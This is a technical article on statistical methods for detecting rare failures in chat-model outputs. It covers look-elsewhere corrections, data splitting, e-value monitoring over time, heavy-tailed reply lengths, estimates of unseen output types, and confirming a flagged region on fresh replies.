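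Many searches have more than one stage. For example, a tester might divide replies by language and tool, scan reply lengths within each group, and report the most surprising group. Choudalakis handles this with what he calls a hypertest. A hypertest, such as BumpHunter, takes the smallest p-value from a set of tests and uses replicas to turn it into a new p-value. Because the result is an ordinary p-value, a hypertest can be one of the tests in a larger hypertest. In the example above, the scan within each group is a hypertest, and the comparison of groups is a larger hypertest made up of those scans. Using p-values at each stage also puts groups of different sizes on the same scale.

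The stages can share replicas, but they need many. Suppose there are 500 independent groups and 1,000 replicas. The smallest possible p-value for a group is 1/1,001, and at least one group reaches this value by chance in 39% of failure-free searches. The global p-value therefore cannot fall below about 0.39, however extreme the real excess is. With 100,000 replicas, the number that the CMS experiment used for each distribution, the limit would be about 0.005.

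There is no uniquely correct set of tests. Choudalakis points out that adding an independent test makes the search sensitive to another kind of fault but raises the size of excess needed to detect all the others. Adding a near-duplicate of an existing test reduces power only slightly, but it is unlikely to find much that the existing test would miss.

### A shortcut for continuous scans

*Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) shows how a scan along one continuous variable can be corrected with about a hundred replicas instead of millions. The method is based on results by the statistician Robert Davies.

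At each position θ, the tester computes q(θ), twice the log-likelihood ratio between a model with an excess at θ and a model without one. In large samples, q is the square of the local significance, so a 4-sigma excess gives q = 16. The maximum of q over the range of θ can exceed a level c only if q starts above c or crosses it from below. The global p-value is therefore at most the probability that q starts above c plus the expected number of upward crossings, N(c).

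High crossings are rare, so measuring N(c) directly would take a huge number of replicas. But crossings of a low level c₀ occur several times in almost every replica, and Davies worked out how their expected number falls as the level rises. For an excess with one adjustable quantity, its size, this gives

p_global ≤ p_local + N(c₀) × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

If the model of the excess has s adjustable quantities, the last term has an extra factor of (c/c₀)^((s−1)/2).

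Suppose a tester scans reply lengths for excesses only and finds an average of 4 upward crossings of the level 0.5 per replica, over 100 replicas. If the real data contain a 4-sigma excess, c = 16 and the local p-value is 0.00003. The last term is 4 × e^(−7.75), or 0.0017, so the global p-value is about 0.002, which corresponds to 2.9 sigma.

The trial factor in this example is about 55. It would be 43 for a 3-sigma excess in the same scan and 68 for a 5-sigma excess. The factor grows with the significance of the excess because the tester also adjusts the position to fit each fluctuation as well as possible, and this adjustment matters more for tall, narrow peaks.

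Gross and Vitells checked the formula on a simulated search for a bump on a smooth background. Across 100 replicas, they counted an average of 4.34 crossings of the level 0.5 per replica. The formula's prediction was very accurate for large excesses when they compared it with about a million simulated searches.

The method requires q(θ) to vary smoothly and to follow a chi-square distribution at each fixed position. It therefore suits windows that normally contain many outputs, and fails for regions that normally contain only one. The scan must also move in steps small enough to catch every crossing. In Grosso and colleagues' simulations, steps about as wide as the bump were small enough at c₀ = 0.5. On much coarser grids, the formula gave trial factors about twice as large as Bonferroni's.

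The correction depends as much on the width of the bump as on the length of the range. Grosso and colleagues' simulated range was 50 times as long as the bump was wide, which explains the trial factor of about 50 at 3.2 sigma. A search for narrower clusters in the same data covers more separate places, so it needs a larger correction. An extension of the method covers scans in two or more dimensions, such as a search of the whole sky for neutrino sources, but it is unusable on an embedding of 256 numbers.

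### When a model chooses the regions

A learned search has no list of regions to count, because the classifier effectively searches every region it can draw. *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (Hein, Nachman and Shih, 2025) measured how badly this distorts p-values and how well two common remedies work.

Their simplest experiment used no machine learning. They drew 25,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, divided the central area into a grid of 25 bins, and picked the bin with the largest excess relative to expectation. They then calculated a p-value for that bin as if they had chosen it in advance. The points contained no anomaly, so a correct p-value would fall below 0.05 in 5% of repetitions, but the smallest of 25 independent p-values would fall below 0.05 in 72% of them.

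They tried three ways of using the data:

- Choosing the bin and testing it on the same data gave p-values that were far too small.
- Choosing the bin on one sample and testing it on another gave correct p-values.
- With five folds, they split the data into five parts, chose a bin using four parts, and counted the points in that bin in the remaining part. They repeated this until each part had served once as the test, then added up the five counts. The p-values were better than with no split, but the smallest ones were still too small.

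Folding fails to correct for the search when the data contain a large chance excess, the kind a tester would want to report. Suppose a bin that normally holds 100 points holds 140 by chance, an excess of 4 sigma. Any four of the five parts will contain about 112 of these points, where 80 would be normal. If this is the largest excess in the data, all five rounds will probably choose the same bin. The five test counts then add up to 140, so the tester gets the full 4-sigma excess with no correction for the search. Folding works well for small excesses, because the noise from splitting the data usually hides them, so different rounds choose different bins and the test counts come out normal.

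More folds made the problem worse. With ten folds, any two rounds share most of their training data, so they are more likely to choose the same bin.

Hein and colleagues found the same pattern with a small neural network and with boosted decision trees, a method that combines many simple splitting rules. Stopping the network's training early, before it could fit much noise, made the five-fold p-values correct on the two-dimensional data. Stopping early made little difference for the trees, because their scores are averages of the training data and so always contain some of its noise.

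They then used simulated collisions that produce two jets of particles. Each sample had 120,000 collisions, with four measurements of the jets per collision. When the data contained no signal, testing on the training data distorted the p-values even more than before. Larger datasets with more measurements give a classifier more fluctuations to fit.

Hein and colleagues next added collisions from a hypothetical heavy particle to measure how much each remedy reduced sensitivity. Classifiers trained on all the data separated this signal from ordinary collisions best, and those trained on half the data did worst. Early stopping also reduced sensitivity, because the network sometimes began to detect the signal only after about 40 passes through the data, and early stopping usually restored a version from the first ten. After correcting the p-values, they concluded that five folds offer a good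 balance between accuracy and sensitivity, provided the analyst accepts a small remaining correction.

### Full calibration or held-out data

Grosso and colleagues prefer to train and test on all the data, then correct the result by repeating the training on replicas. They call this the gold standard when there is enough computing power. They argue that replicas give correct p-values even when the model overfits, and that this approach uses all the data. Splitting the data also gives correct p-values but leaves fewer failures for both training and testing. They regard folding as an approximation that nobody has shown to be reliable for very small p-values.

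The argument that the p-values are correct is sound, but using all the data doesn't guarantee the most power. Overfitting still reduces power, as it did with SparKer's extra kernels. A model that overfits heavily might have more power when tested on held-out data, where its false clusters disappear.

Nobody has measured how the options compare. Grosso and colleagues say it is an open question how much power splitting and folding lose relative to full calibration, and how that loss depends on the kind of signal and the amount of data. Hein and colleagues come closest to an answer, but they corrected their p-values with a curve fitted to signal-free runs. They couldn't fit the curve for the trees or for the network without early stopping, the cases in which the choice matters most, because some p-values from the training data were exactly zero. They also ran only ten trials at each signal strength,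 and neither group used outputs from a generative model.

With fixed regions, we can calculate how splitting affects the running example. The tester divides the 100,000 outputs at random into two halves, so each of the 100,000 regions should contain an average of 0.5 outputs in each half. Suppose the 11 outputs in the region with the failures divide into five in the half used for selection and six in the half used for testing. The tester selects every region with five or more outputs, which will also include about 17 normal regions by chance. Six outputs in the testing half, against an expected 0.5, give a p-value of 0.000014. Bonferroni correction for the 18 selected regions raises this to 0.00025, which is still lower than the 0.001 from searching all the data at once. If six outputs land in the selection half and five in the testing half, the corrected p-value is 0.003. In about 27% of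 random splits, fewer than five land in the selection half and the tester drops the region.

Splitting the data is a reasonable choice even with only ten failures, as long as the tester carries several candidates forward instead of only the best one. For a learned search with a few adjustable parts, such as SparKer, full calibration is practical and probably better. If the model takes hours to train, a split is the simplest way to get a p-value that someone else can trust. A tester using folds should run the whole procedure on at least a few dozen replicas to measure the error in the p-values, though so few replicas won't reveal errors in the smallest ones.

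### Who decides what counts as elsewhere

All these corrections assume someone has defined the search. Grosso and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with people in different roles at a physics laboratory. A graduate student counts the places examined in one analysis. The head of the experiment could count every analysis the collaboration has run, and the director of the laboratory could count every experiment. A 3-sigma excess that looks interesting to the student may therefore look completely ordinary to the director.

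The five-sigma convention began as a correction for the number of places searched across a whole field. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. By chance alone, about three would reach four sigma each year, but only one would reach five sigma every 35 years.

A company that tests chat models has the same problem. Suppose 20 teams each run 50 independent searches and report anything with a global p-value below 0.001. There is a 63% chance that at least one team reports a fault that doesn't exist, even though every team corrected its own searches properly.

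Which searches to correct for should probably depend on the decision that the result will inform. If a release committee will stop a launch when any team raises an alarm, its false-alarm rate depends on all 1,000 searches, so it should set the threshold to account for all of them. A team that only wants to know which replies to read next can correct for its own search alone.

Within one team, the correction should cover everything the tester tried on the data before choosing what to report, including embeddings that found nothing. A tester who tries five embeddings and mentions only the one with a striking result has run five searches, and readers of the report can't tell. The fair procedure is to run all five on the same replicas and compare the smallest observed p-value with the smallest from each replica. Because the embeddings describe the same replies, their results will be correlated,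 so the correction will usually multiply the smallest p-value by less than five.

Trying several sets of prompts works in much the same way, but new prompts produce new replies. The results are therefore closer to independent, and the penalty is closer to the full number of sets.

Grosso and colleagues recommend that every global p-value come with a statement of what the analyst scanned and why. For searches without a specific signal in mind, they suggest following up any result with a global significance above three sigma, then requiring five sigma from a targeted test on new data. A chatbot tester could use a lower threshold for the first step, because new replies are easier to produce than new particle collisions.

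### Testing every day

A company that monitors a deployed model searches repeatedly over time as well as across regions. If it tests one region each day on new data at a 5% false-positive rate, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Even with a three-sigma threshold, the chance over a year is 39%. If the company instead adds each day's outputs to one growing sample, false alarms accumulate more slowly, because each day's result is similar to the previous day's. But the largest excess seen so far still keeps rising slowly, and would eventually cross any fixed threshold.

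*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect in systems where one language model judges another's outputs. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanging streams from one dataset and 67% from another. In streams where the researchers introduced a change, the test often raised an alarm before the change occurred.

A tester who knows the schedule can divide the permitted error among the planned tests. A total of 5% over a year of daily tests allows 0.014% per test. E-values are more flexible because they let the tester check the evidence at any time and stop once it is strong enough.

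An e-value is a non-negative number E whose average is at most 1 if nothing is wrong. Large values are evidence of a fault. Since the average is at most 1, the probability that E reaches 1/α if nothing is wrong is at most α, so an e-value of 1,000 is at least as convincing as a p-value of 0.001.

We can think of E as the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that something is wrong. Suppose the old and new models answer the same prompts each day. If nothing is wrong, each output that falls in a chosen region is equally likely to come from either model. The gambler multiplies the money by 1.5 when the output comes from the new model and by 0.5 when it comes from the old one. These average to 1, so nobody can expect to make money from a fair coin. After n outputs from the new model and m from the old one, the gambler has

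E = 1.5ⁿ × 0.5ᵐ

A running total of this kind is called an e-process. Ville's inequality states that, if nothing is wrong, the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The company can therefore check after every output and act as soon as E reaches 1,000.

This freedom reduces power somewhat. For 30 outputs from the new model and 10 from the old one, E is 187, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The ordinary p-value for the same counts, with the sample size fixed in advance, was 0.0011.

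Tests that use e-values still need to correct for searching many regions. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, however dependent they are, and *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) concludes from this that no multiple-testing correction is necessary. That is true only in the sense that averaging already includes the correction. With 100,000 regions, one region's e-value has to reach 100 million to bring the average up to 1,000 by itself.

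Suppose a region normally receives one output a day from each model, and a fault in the new model adds two more. A tester who watches only that region would typically reach 1,000 after about 13 days, while one who averages over 100,000 regions would need about 35. The tester can shorten the wait by giving more weight to regions that seem more likely to contain faults, as long as the weights add up to 1 and don't depend on the data.

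The gambler also loses money while the model is working properly. After 100 normal days, the stake in this example would typically have shrunk so much that a new fault would have to last about 55 days just to bring it back to £1. A practical solution is to start a new e-process each month. If each has a threshold of 1,000, the chance of any false alarm from the 12 processes started in a year is at most 1.2%.

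Each bet can depend on everything observed before it, which is useful for learned searches. Each night, the tester could train a model on all past outputs and use it to choose the regions and the sizes of the bets for the next day's outputs. Every output would be tested before it was used for training, so the circularity that spoils folding would not arise. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-values to audits in which the tester keeps adapting the test cases. It is still unclear how to bet well against a fault that nobody has described. Grosso and colleagues identify this as an open problem, since the most efficient bets require a specific alternative.

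The guarantee also depends on the bets being fair. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) discusses a monitor that bets on the scores a model receives at each step of a task, using the ratio between the score distributions of failed and successful runs. Developers must estimate these distributions from past runs, so the guarantee holds only with high probability over the sample of those runs.

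Changes outside the model can make a bet unfair too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in users, prompts, retrieved documents and tools among the things that can alter a deployed system's behaviour. The remedy is again to run the old model on the same prompts in the same environment, which requires generating a second set of replies. The company could generate fewer replies by running both models on a random sample of each day's prompts, but a smaller sample would take longer to reveal a rare fault.

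## Where heavy-tailed outputs break the methods

Many of the methods described so far work only if no single output can change the result by much. A chatbot that usually writes 300 words but occasionally writes 50,000 violates that condition. Such extreme values mostly affect averages and the formulas built on them. Outputs can also fall into so many types that most types appear once or never. This mostly affects tests for novelty, which can flag a normal output merely because it is new. Statisticians call both situations "heavy-tailed".

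### The tail index

Mikosch and Račkauskas (2010), in *The limit distribution of the maximum increment of a random walk*, use a standard definition of a heavy-tailed quantity X. For large x,

P(X > x) ≈ L(x) / x^α

where α is the tail index and L(x) changes more slowly than any power of x, as a constant or a logarithm does. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. If α is 1.5, values above 2,000 are only about 2.8 times rarer than values above 1,000. In a normal distribution, by contrast, values six standard deviations above the mean are more than a million times rarer than values three standard deviations above it.

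The variance is infinite if α is below 2, and the mean is infinite if α is below 1. When the variance is infinite, the sample variance keeps growing as the tester collects more outputs. Every chatbot has a maximum reply length, so the true variance of its reply lengths is finite. But if the maximum is far above the typical length, samples behave as though the variance were infinite until they contain many replies at the limit.

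### How heavy the tails of reply lengths are

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On average, the 90th percentile of a prompt's answer lengths was 4.6 times the median, and the 99th percentile was 10.8 times the median. An exponential distribution, a standard example of a light tail, gives ratios of 3.3 and 6.6. The 99th percentile was 16.5 times the median for conversation and roleplay, but only 6.9 times for code, close to the exponential ratio.

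They then fitted several distributions to the 100 lengths for each prompt. The log-t distribution, in which the logarithm of length follows Student's t distribution, passed a KS test for 93% of prompts, compared with 60% for the log-normal and 11% for the exponential. Without a length limit, a log-t distribution has no finite mean. However, 100 replies contain almost no information about lengths that occur less than once in 100, and a KS test is too lenient when the curve was fitted to the same data.

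Zheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. Suppose each reply has its own probability p of stopping after any given token, and the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1). The chance that a reply exceeds n tokens then falls as 1/n^α. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, for example, the chance is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

so α is 1. The argument requires some replies to have a tiny chance of stopping at every step, which fits a model stuck in a loop better than a model finishing a long program. It also disagrees with the fitted curve, since the tail of a log-t distribution eventually falls more slowly than any power of n.

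*Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also describes reply lengths as consistent with heavy tails. In its six main examples, each based on 100 replies to one prompt, the longest reply was between 2 and 4 times the median. An exponential distribution would typically give a ratio of about 7, so these examples are poor evidence of a heavy tail.

Other measurements suggest lighter tails. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits gamma distributions, which have light tails, to the lengths of two models' solutions to mathematics problems. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that lengths for standard models are roughly log-normal, which would give them a finite variance. For reasoning models, it reports two peaks, at the length limits.

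Reply lengths are therefore clearly skewed, but these studies don't show that the tail index α is below 2. The same is true of cost when a provider charges by the token. Testers can check their own data by dividing the square of the largest value by the sum of all the squares. As the sample grows, this ratio shrinks towards zero if the variance is finite, but not if α is below 2.

### One output can dominate an average

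Suppose the shortest reply has 100 tokens, and the chance that a reply exceeds x tokens is (100/x)^1.5. The tail index is then 1.5, the mean is 300 tokens and the median is about 160. The longest of n replies typically has about 100 × n^(2/3) tokens. For 100,000 replies that is about 215,000 tokens if there is no length limit, and this one reply raises the sample mean by more than two tokens.

The largest of n values is generally on the order of n^(1/α), so it moves the mean by about n^(1/α)/n. With α = 1.5, this is n^(−1/3), and the error of the sample mean shrinks at the same rate. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many outputs, compared with 100 times as many when the variance is finite and the error shrinks as n^(−1/2).

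Searching by region makes the problem worse. If the tester divides the 100,000 replies into 1,000 regions of 100 and compares average lengths, the region with the longest reply will average about 2,400 tokens instead of 300. The search will probably report that region even though nothing is wrong with the model.

Mikosch and Račkauskas prove a general version of this for scans along a sequence of measurements. The scan adds up the values in every window, divides each sum by the square root of the window's length, and takes the largest result. For normally distributed data, this maximum follows a Gumbel distribution in large samples, after suitable rescaling. For heavy-tailed data, it follows a Fréchet distribution, as the largest single value does. The long windows, which are meant to detect clusters, no longer affect the limiting distribution. This happens for every tail index, including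 those above 2, where the variance is finite.

Dividing by a different power of the window's length helps somewhat. Mikosch and Račkauskas state that a scan of n outputs can then detect a run of raised values if the run's length is on the order of n^θ, where θ is greater than both 1/α and 2/(2 + α). Ignoring constant factors, a run among 100,000 outputs would need more than about 100 members if α = 3 and more than about 2,000 if α = 1.5, so ten failures would be far too few.

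### Formulas and replicas that leave out extremes

The Gross–Vitells formula requires a statistic that follows a chi-square distribution at each position, and one based on sums of heavy-tailed values may not.

The error is large even with a milder tail. Let the shortest reply again have 100 tokens, but let α be 3, so the mean is 150 tokens and the standard deviation is 87. The total length of 100 replies then has a standard deviation of 870, and one reply of about 4,500 tokens can raise the total by five standard deviations. The chance that at least one of the 100 replies is that long is about one in 1,000. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a five-sigma excess is one in 3.5 million, so false five-sigma results would be thousands of times more common than expected.

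The same danger arises when a tester fits a chi-square curve to 200 replicas and extrapolates far beyond them. Even when the tail is light, one formula may not suit every case. Kabluchko and Wang (2012), in *Limiting distribution for the maximal standardized increment of a random walk*, show that the distribution of a scan's maximum depends strongly on the distribution of the data.

Replicas avoid these formulas, but bootstrap replicas resample the reference, so they can't contain a reply longer than the longest one in it. Suppose the test statistic is the length of the longest reply, and the test and reference samples are the same size. If nothing is wrong, the longest reply across both samples has a 50% chance of being in the test sample. When it is, the test result will exceed every replica's, however many the tester generates.

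Shuffling the labels "test" and "reference" avoids this. The longest reply lands in the shuffled test sample about half the time, so the p-value is about 0.5, as it should be.

### Density ratios with infinite variance

A density ratio r(x) = p_test(x)/p_ref(x) becomes a weight when a tester uses it to make reference outputs resemble test outputs. The average weight over the reference distribution is 1, but the average squared weight is

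∫ p_test(x)² / p_ref(x) dx

This can be infinite if the reference has the thinner tail, because p_ref then falls towards zero much faster than p_test.

The weights can have infinite variance even when neither distribution is heavy-tailed. Suppose reply lengths follow exponential distributions with a mean of 200 tokens in the reference sample and 400 in the test sample. The ratio of test density to reference density at length x is ½e^(x/400), so a reference reply of 2,000 tokens has a weight of 74. About five of 100,000 reference replies are at least that long, compared with about 670 of 100,000 test replies, so the weighted estimate represents the long test replies with very few reference replies. The chance that a reference reply's weight exceeds t is 1/(4t²) for t above ½, so the weights have a tail index of exactly 2 and infinite variance. If both distributions have power-law tails, the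 variance is infinite when the reference's tail index is at least twice the test sample's.

NPLM has a related weakness, because its loss function adds up estimates of this ratio over the reference outputs. A few long reference replies could determine the whole sum. A safer quantity is

p_test(x) / [½ p_test(x) + ½ p_ref(x)]

which never exceeds 2. For equal samples, this is twice the probability given by an ideal classifier. The price is that a region where test outputs are 50 times too common looks almost the same as one where they are 500 times too common.

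### When most types are rare

The distribution of output types can be heavy-tailed even without extreme values. If the tester assigns each output to a type, such as a combination of topic, language, format and tools, a few types may cover most outputs while many thousands of others appear once or not at all.

Language models already show this pattern in single tokens. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) examines more than 100,000 of Llama 3.1's next-token probability distributions on Wikipedia text. Among the 12,825 most likely tokens, the probability of the token ranked r fell roughly as 1/r^1.8. The power law fails beyond about rank 100,000, where probabilities dropped much faster. Whole replies combine many tokens, so long replies repeat exactly even less often than single tokens do.

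The Good–Turing estimate approximates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next output belongs to a type absent from the sample. It is the share of sampled outputs that are the only ones of their type. If 20,000 of 100,000 reference outputs are the only ones of their type, about 20% of new normal outputs will match nothing in the reference.

The reason is simple. Imagine drawing n + 1 outputs and setting the last one aside. It matches none of the others exactly when its type appears once among the n + 1. Each output was equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is the expected share of outputs with unique types. In symbols,

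E[K₁(n + 1)] / (n + 1) = Σ_y p_y (1 − p_y)ⁿ

where K₁(n + 1) is the number of types that appear exactly once among n + 1 outputs, and p_y is the probability of type y. The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after n outputs. The tester has n outputs rather than n + 1, but *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the resulting bias falls as 1/n.

The estimate of the missing mass is accurate for large samples. A guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) implies that, with 100,000 independent outputs, the error is at most 1.6 percentage points with 95% probability, whatever the distribution of types. The missing mass itself also varies little between samples of this size. The bounds in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) imply that the chance of it being more than one percentage point above its average is at most 0.00005.

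In the example, a test sample of 100,000 normal outputs would contain about 20,000 that match nothing in the reference. If ten failures also match nothing, a tester who flags every unmatched output will find about one failure per 2,000 flagged outputs. A conformal p-value correctly shows that novelty alone is weak evidence of failure, because about 20% of held-out reference outputs also match nothing, which gives a novel output a p-value of about 0.2.

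Ten new outputs of the same type are better evidence, but they still need a correction for the number of types. Suppose 2,000 types each appear ten times in total across a reference sample and a test sample of equal size. The chance that all ten outputs of a given type fall in the test sample is one in 1,024, so about two types will do so by accident. If the reference sample is ten times as large as the test sample, the chance for each type falls to one in 26 billion.

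Rare types also distort Pearson's chi-square test. If a bin has an expected count of 0.01, a single harmless output in it adds 98 to the statistic, almost as much as ten failures add to a bin with an expected count of 1. Bootstrap replicas don't help, because they never include a type absent from the reference, even though a fifth of normal test outputs belong to such types.

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the tester defines a type and collects the sample. If every distinct text is its own type, nearly every long reply is new. *Forking* (2026) gives the identity above for a model's continuations of one fixed context, and warns that pooling contexts requires a model of how often each one occurs. With only one reply per prompt, every reply is unique for its prompt, so the estimate within prompts is useless. In the chat-model set-up described earlier, the old model writes four replies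 to each prompt. The tester can then estimate the chance that a new reply would match none of three earlier replies to the same prompt by calculating the share of replies that are the only one of their type among their prompt's four.

### Estimating the shape of a tail

A tester might hope to avoid all this by measuring the tail and correcting for it. The usual method is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values above a high threshold u. If y is the amount by which a value exceeds u, the fitted probability of an excess no larger than y is

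G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail with index α = 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and when ξ is negative, the values have an upper limit. Extreme value theory shows that this formula fits the excesses of many distributions once the threshold is high enough.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether ξ reveals differences between models that averages miss. Four models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings that can lead to toxic text. A classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Zhou looked for two models with similar average scores but different tail shapes, and fixed five checks before the main runs:

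1. The two models' mean scores must be nearly equal.
2. The averages of their worst 10% of scores must be nearly equal.
3. Each model must have at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. A goodness-of-fit test must not reject the generalised Pareto curve.
5. The estimate of ξ must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points in either direction.

A pair that passed all five would count as a finding only if the 95% confidence intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

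The checks caught three misleading results. One came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which adding noise to one model's input embeddings appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. Both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test, but each estimate was based on only 100 scores. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916.

The main runs gave values of ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which would imply a tail index near 1, impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. The goodness-of-fit test also rejected the curve for three of the four models. Many of the most toxic completions had scores just below 1. After Zhou replaced each score s with its logit, log[s/(1 − s)], the fits at the 99th percentile passed the test for all four models, with ξ between −0.18 and 0.

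On the logit scale, one pair of models seemed to have different tail shapes, but only with the threshold at the 97th percentile. Each model's shape estimate had a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.19 as the threshold moved. The pair's estimates differed by 0.14, and this difference failed the stability check.

Zhou found no pair of models that passed every check, but this is weak evidence that the tails are the same. Only one pair had similar enough averages to compare, and its estimates differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10. Zhou reported this result at the 99th percentile, where 30,000 prompts leave only about 300 scores per model, fewer than the 500 the third check requires. With so few scores, the difference has a standard error of about 0.08. Zhou also chose the logit scale and the 99th percentile after seeing the data, and acknowledges choosing the threshold post hoc.

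A tail index, like a density, depends on the scale of measurement. If a logit has an exponential tail, the corresponding odds, s/(1 − s), have a power-law tail. Neither scale is more correct, so the paper goes too far in calling the light tails on the logit scale the true ones. However, a tester who averages odds will have more trouble with extreme values than one who averages logits.

Zhou repeated the analysis with an unlikelihood score, the average negative log-probability that a second language model assigned to each completion's tokens. This score has no upper limit, but the goodness-of-fit test still rejected the curve for every model at three thresholds. The highest scores came from website code, stray end markers and unnatural instructions. A single tail curve combines these outputs, which a search for localised failures would treat as separate regions.

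The amount of data needed is another obstacle. To detect a difference of Δ in ξ with 80% power at the 5% level, the tester needs about

15.7 (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

scores above the threshold for each model. For ξ near zero and a difference of 0.10, that is about 1,570 scores, or 31,400 outputs if the threshold is the 95th percentile. The formula applies to a change in the whole tail. Ten failures among the top 5,000 scores would hardly move the estimate.

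### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to count the outputs that fall in a region chosen beforehand. If nothing is wrong and the outputs are independent, this count follows the same binomial or Poisson formula however extreme the values are. A 215,000-token reply adds one to the count of replies above 10,000 tokens, just as a 10,001-token reply does. But the tester loses the information about how far each reply exceeds the threshold.

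Ranks keep more information. The tester replaces the shortest length with 1, the next shortest with 2 and so on, then scans the ranks. *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues, 2015) shows that this keeps the intended false-positive rate for any distribution of non-anomalous values. The tester needs to calibrate the scan only once for each sample size, because the ranks are always the same set of numbers. For normally distributed data and clusters that are not too small, the signal must be 1.023 times as large as the best scan of the original values requires, which is equivalent to needing about 5% more outputs.

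Rank-based methods can miss very small clusters because each output contributes only limited evidence. In a sequence of 100,000 outputs, the condition in Arias-Castro and colleagues' theorem can't hold for a cluster of fewer than about eight, even if every member outranks nearly every normal output. They also give an example where no method could do better. In 100,000 fair coin tosses, chance alone typically produces a run of about 16 heads, so no test can reliably detect a planted run of eight.

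Shuffling the labels of exchangeable samples also keeps the false-positive rate correct, but it doesn't make a bad statistic more powerful. If one reply has 215,000 tokens, it will dominate the difference between average lengths in the shuffled data too, and a real but smaller difference won't stand out. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that a scan of the original values calibrated by shuffling is nearly as powerful as one calibrated with the known distribution of normal data, but only if the extreme values are limited. When they aren't, they suggest censoring large values before the scan.

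Capping works well for comparing averages. In the earlier example with α = 1.5, counting every reply above 10,000 tokens as exactly 10,000 lowers the mean from 300 to 280 tokens. It also reduces the standard deviation from infinity to about 540, so the mean of 100,000 replies has a standard error of only 1.7 tokens. If nothing is wrong, capping lowers the expected mean of both samples by the same amount, so the bias cancels. The tester should count the capped replies separately, since runaway replies may be the failure.

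A median is less sensitive to extremes than an average. Wang and colleagues used the median length of 16 replies to each prompt as the target for a length predictor, because a single reply or an average could be misleading. But a median is poor for finding rare failures, because ten unusually long replies among 100,000 barely move it.

For embeddings, a bounded kernel has a similar effect to a cap. A Gaussian kernel gives every pair of outputs a similarity between 0 and 1, so one distant output can't dominate MMD. Limits on the amplitudes have the same effect in SparKer. The tester still has to choose the kernel's width carefully, because extreme outputs increase a width based on average distances. Once an output is much further away than the width, moving it further makes almost no difference, so the test may not distinguish a very long reply from a far longer one.

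A larger reference sample reduces both problems, but only slowly when there are many rare types. If types of reply followed the same power law as Llama's tokens, increasing the reference from 100,000 to 1,000,000 outputs would cut the share of unmatched normal outputs from 20% to about 7%. Another tenfold increase would cut it to 2.6%. Merging similar types requires fewer reference outputs, but the failure may go unnoticed within a merged type.

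The table shows which methods remain valid, meaning that they keep the intended false-positive rate.

| Method | With extreme values | With many rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counts in fixed regions | Valid | Valid, but many regions are nearly empty |
| KS test and rank scans | Valid | Valid |
| Conformal p-values | Valid | Valid, but novelty alone is weak evidence |
| Shuffled labels | Valid, but averages lose power | Valid |
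| MMD with a bounded kernel and shuffled labels | Valid | Valid, but exact matches are scarce |
| Normal-distribution formulas for averages | Unreliable | Not applicable |
| Gross–Vitells and chi-square formulas | Unreliable for sums of extreme values | Unreliable when expected counts are small |
| Unbounded density-ratio weights | Unreliable if the reference has the thinner tail | Undefined for types missing from the reference |
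| Bootstrap replicas | Unreliable for maxima | Omit unseen types |

A valid method can still lose power when outputs are heavy-tailed, because more normal outputs are as extreme as the failures. Suppose ten of 100,000 replies get stuck in a loop and exceed 10,000 tokens. If normal lengths were exponential with a mean of 300 tokens, no normal reply would be that long, and the ten would be obvious. If normal lengths were instead heavy-tailed, with the same mean and a tail index of 1.5, about 100 normal replies would also exceed 10,000 tokens, and the ten failures would raise that count by only one standard deviation. The tester would need a second property, such as how often a reply repeats itself, to distinguish the loops from normal long replies.

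## Confirming a finding, measuring its rate and interpreting an empty search

When a search flags a region, the cause may be a real failure, a chance cluster, a fault in the data or a harmless pattern in the model's outputs. When a search flags nothing, the model may be sound or the search may have been too weak.

### Testing the flagged region on fresh outputs

In the running example, the tester searched 100,000 regions and found one that contained 11 outputs when only one was expected. To confirm the finding, the tester has the model answer 100,000 new prompts from the same source and counts the replies that fall in that region, keeping the embedding network and the region's boundary the same. Because the tester is now testing one region instead of 100,000, six outputs there are enough for three sigma. If the failure really occurs ten times per 100,000 replies, the new sample has a 96%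 chance of putting at least six outputs in the region.

The true rate is probably lower than the rate estimated from the search, because the tester picked this region for its high count. If the true rate is five per 100,000, the chance of confirmation falls to 55%. Drawing 300,000 new replies would raise that chance to 98%, so the confirmation sample should be larger than the original sample if possible.

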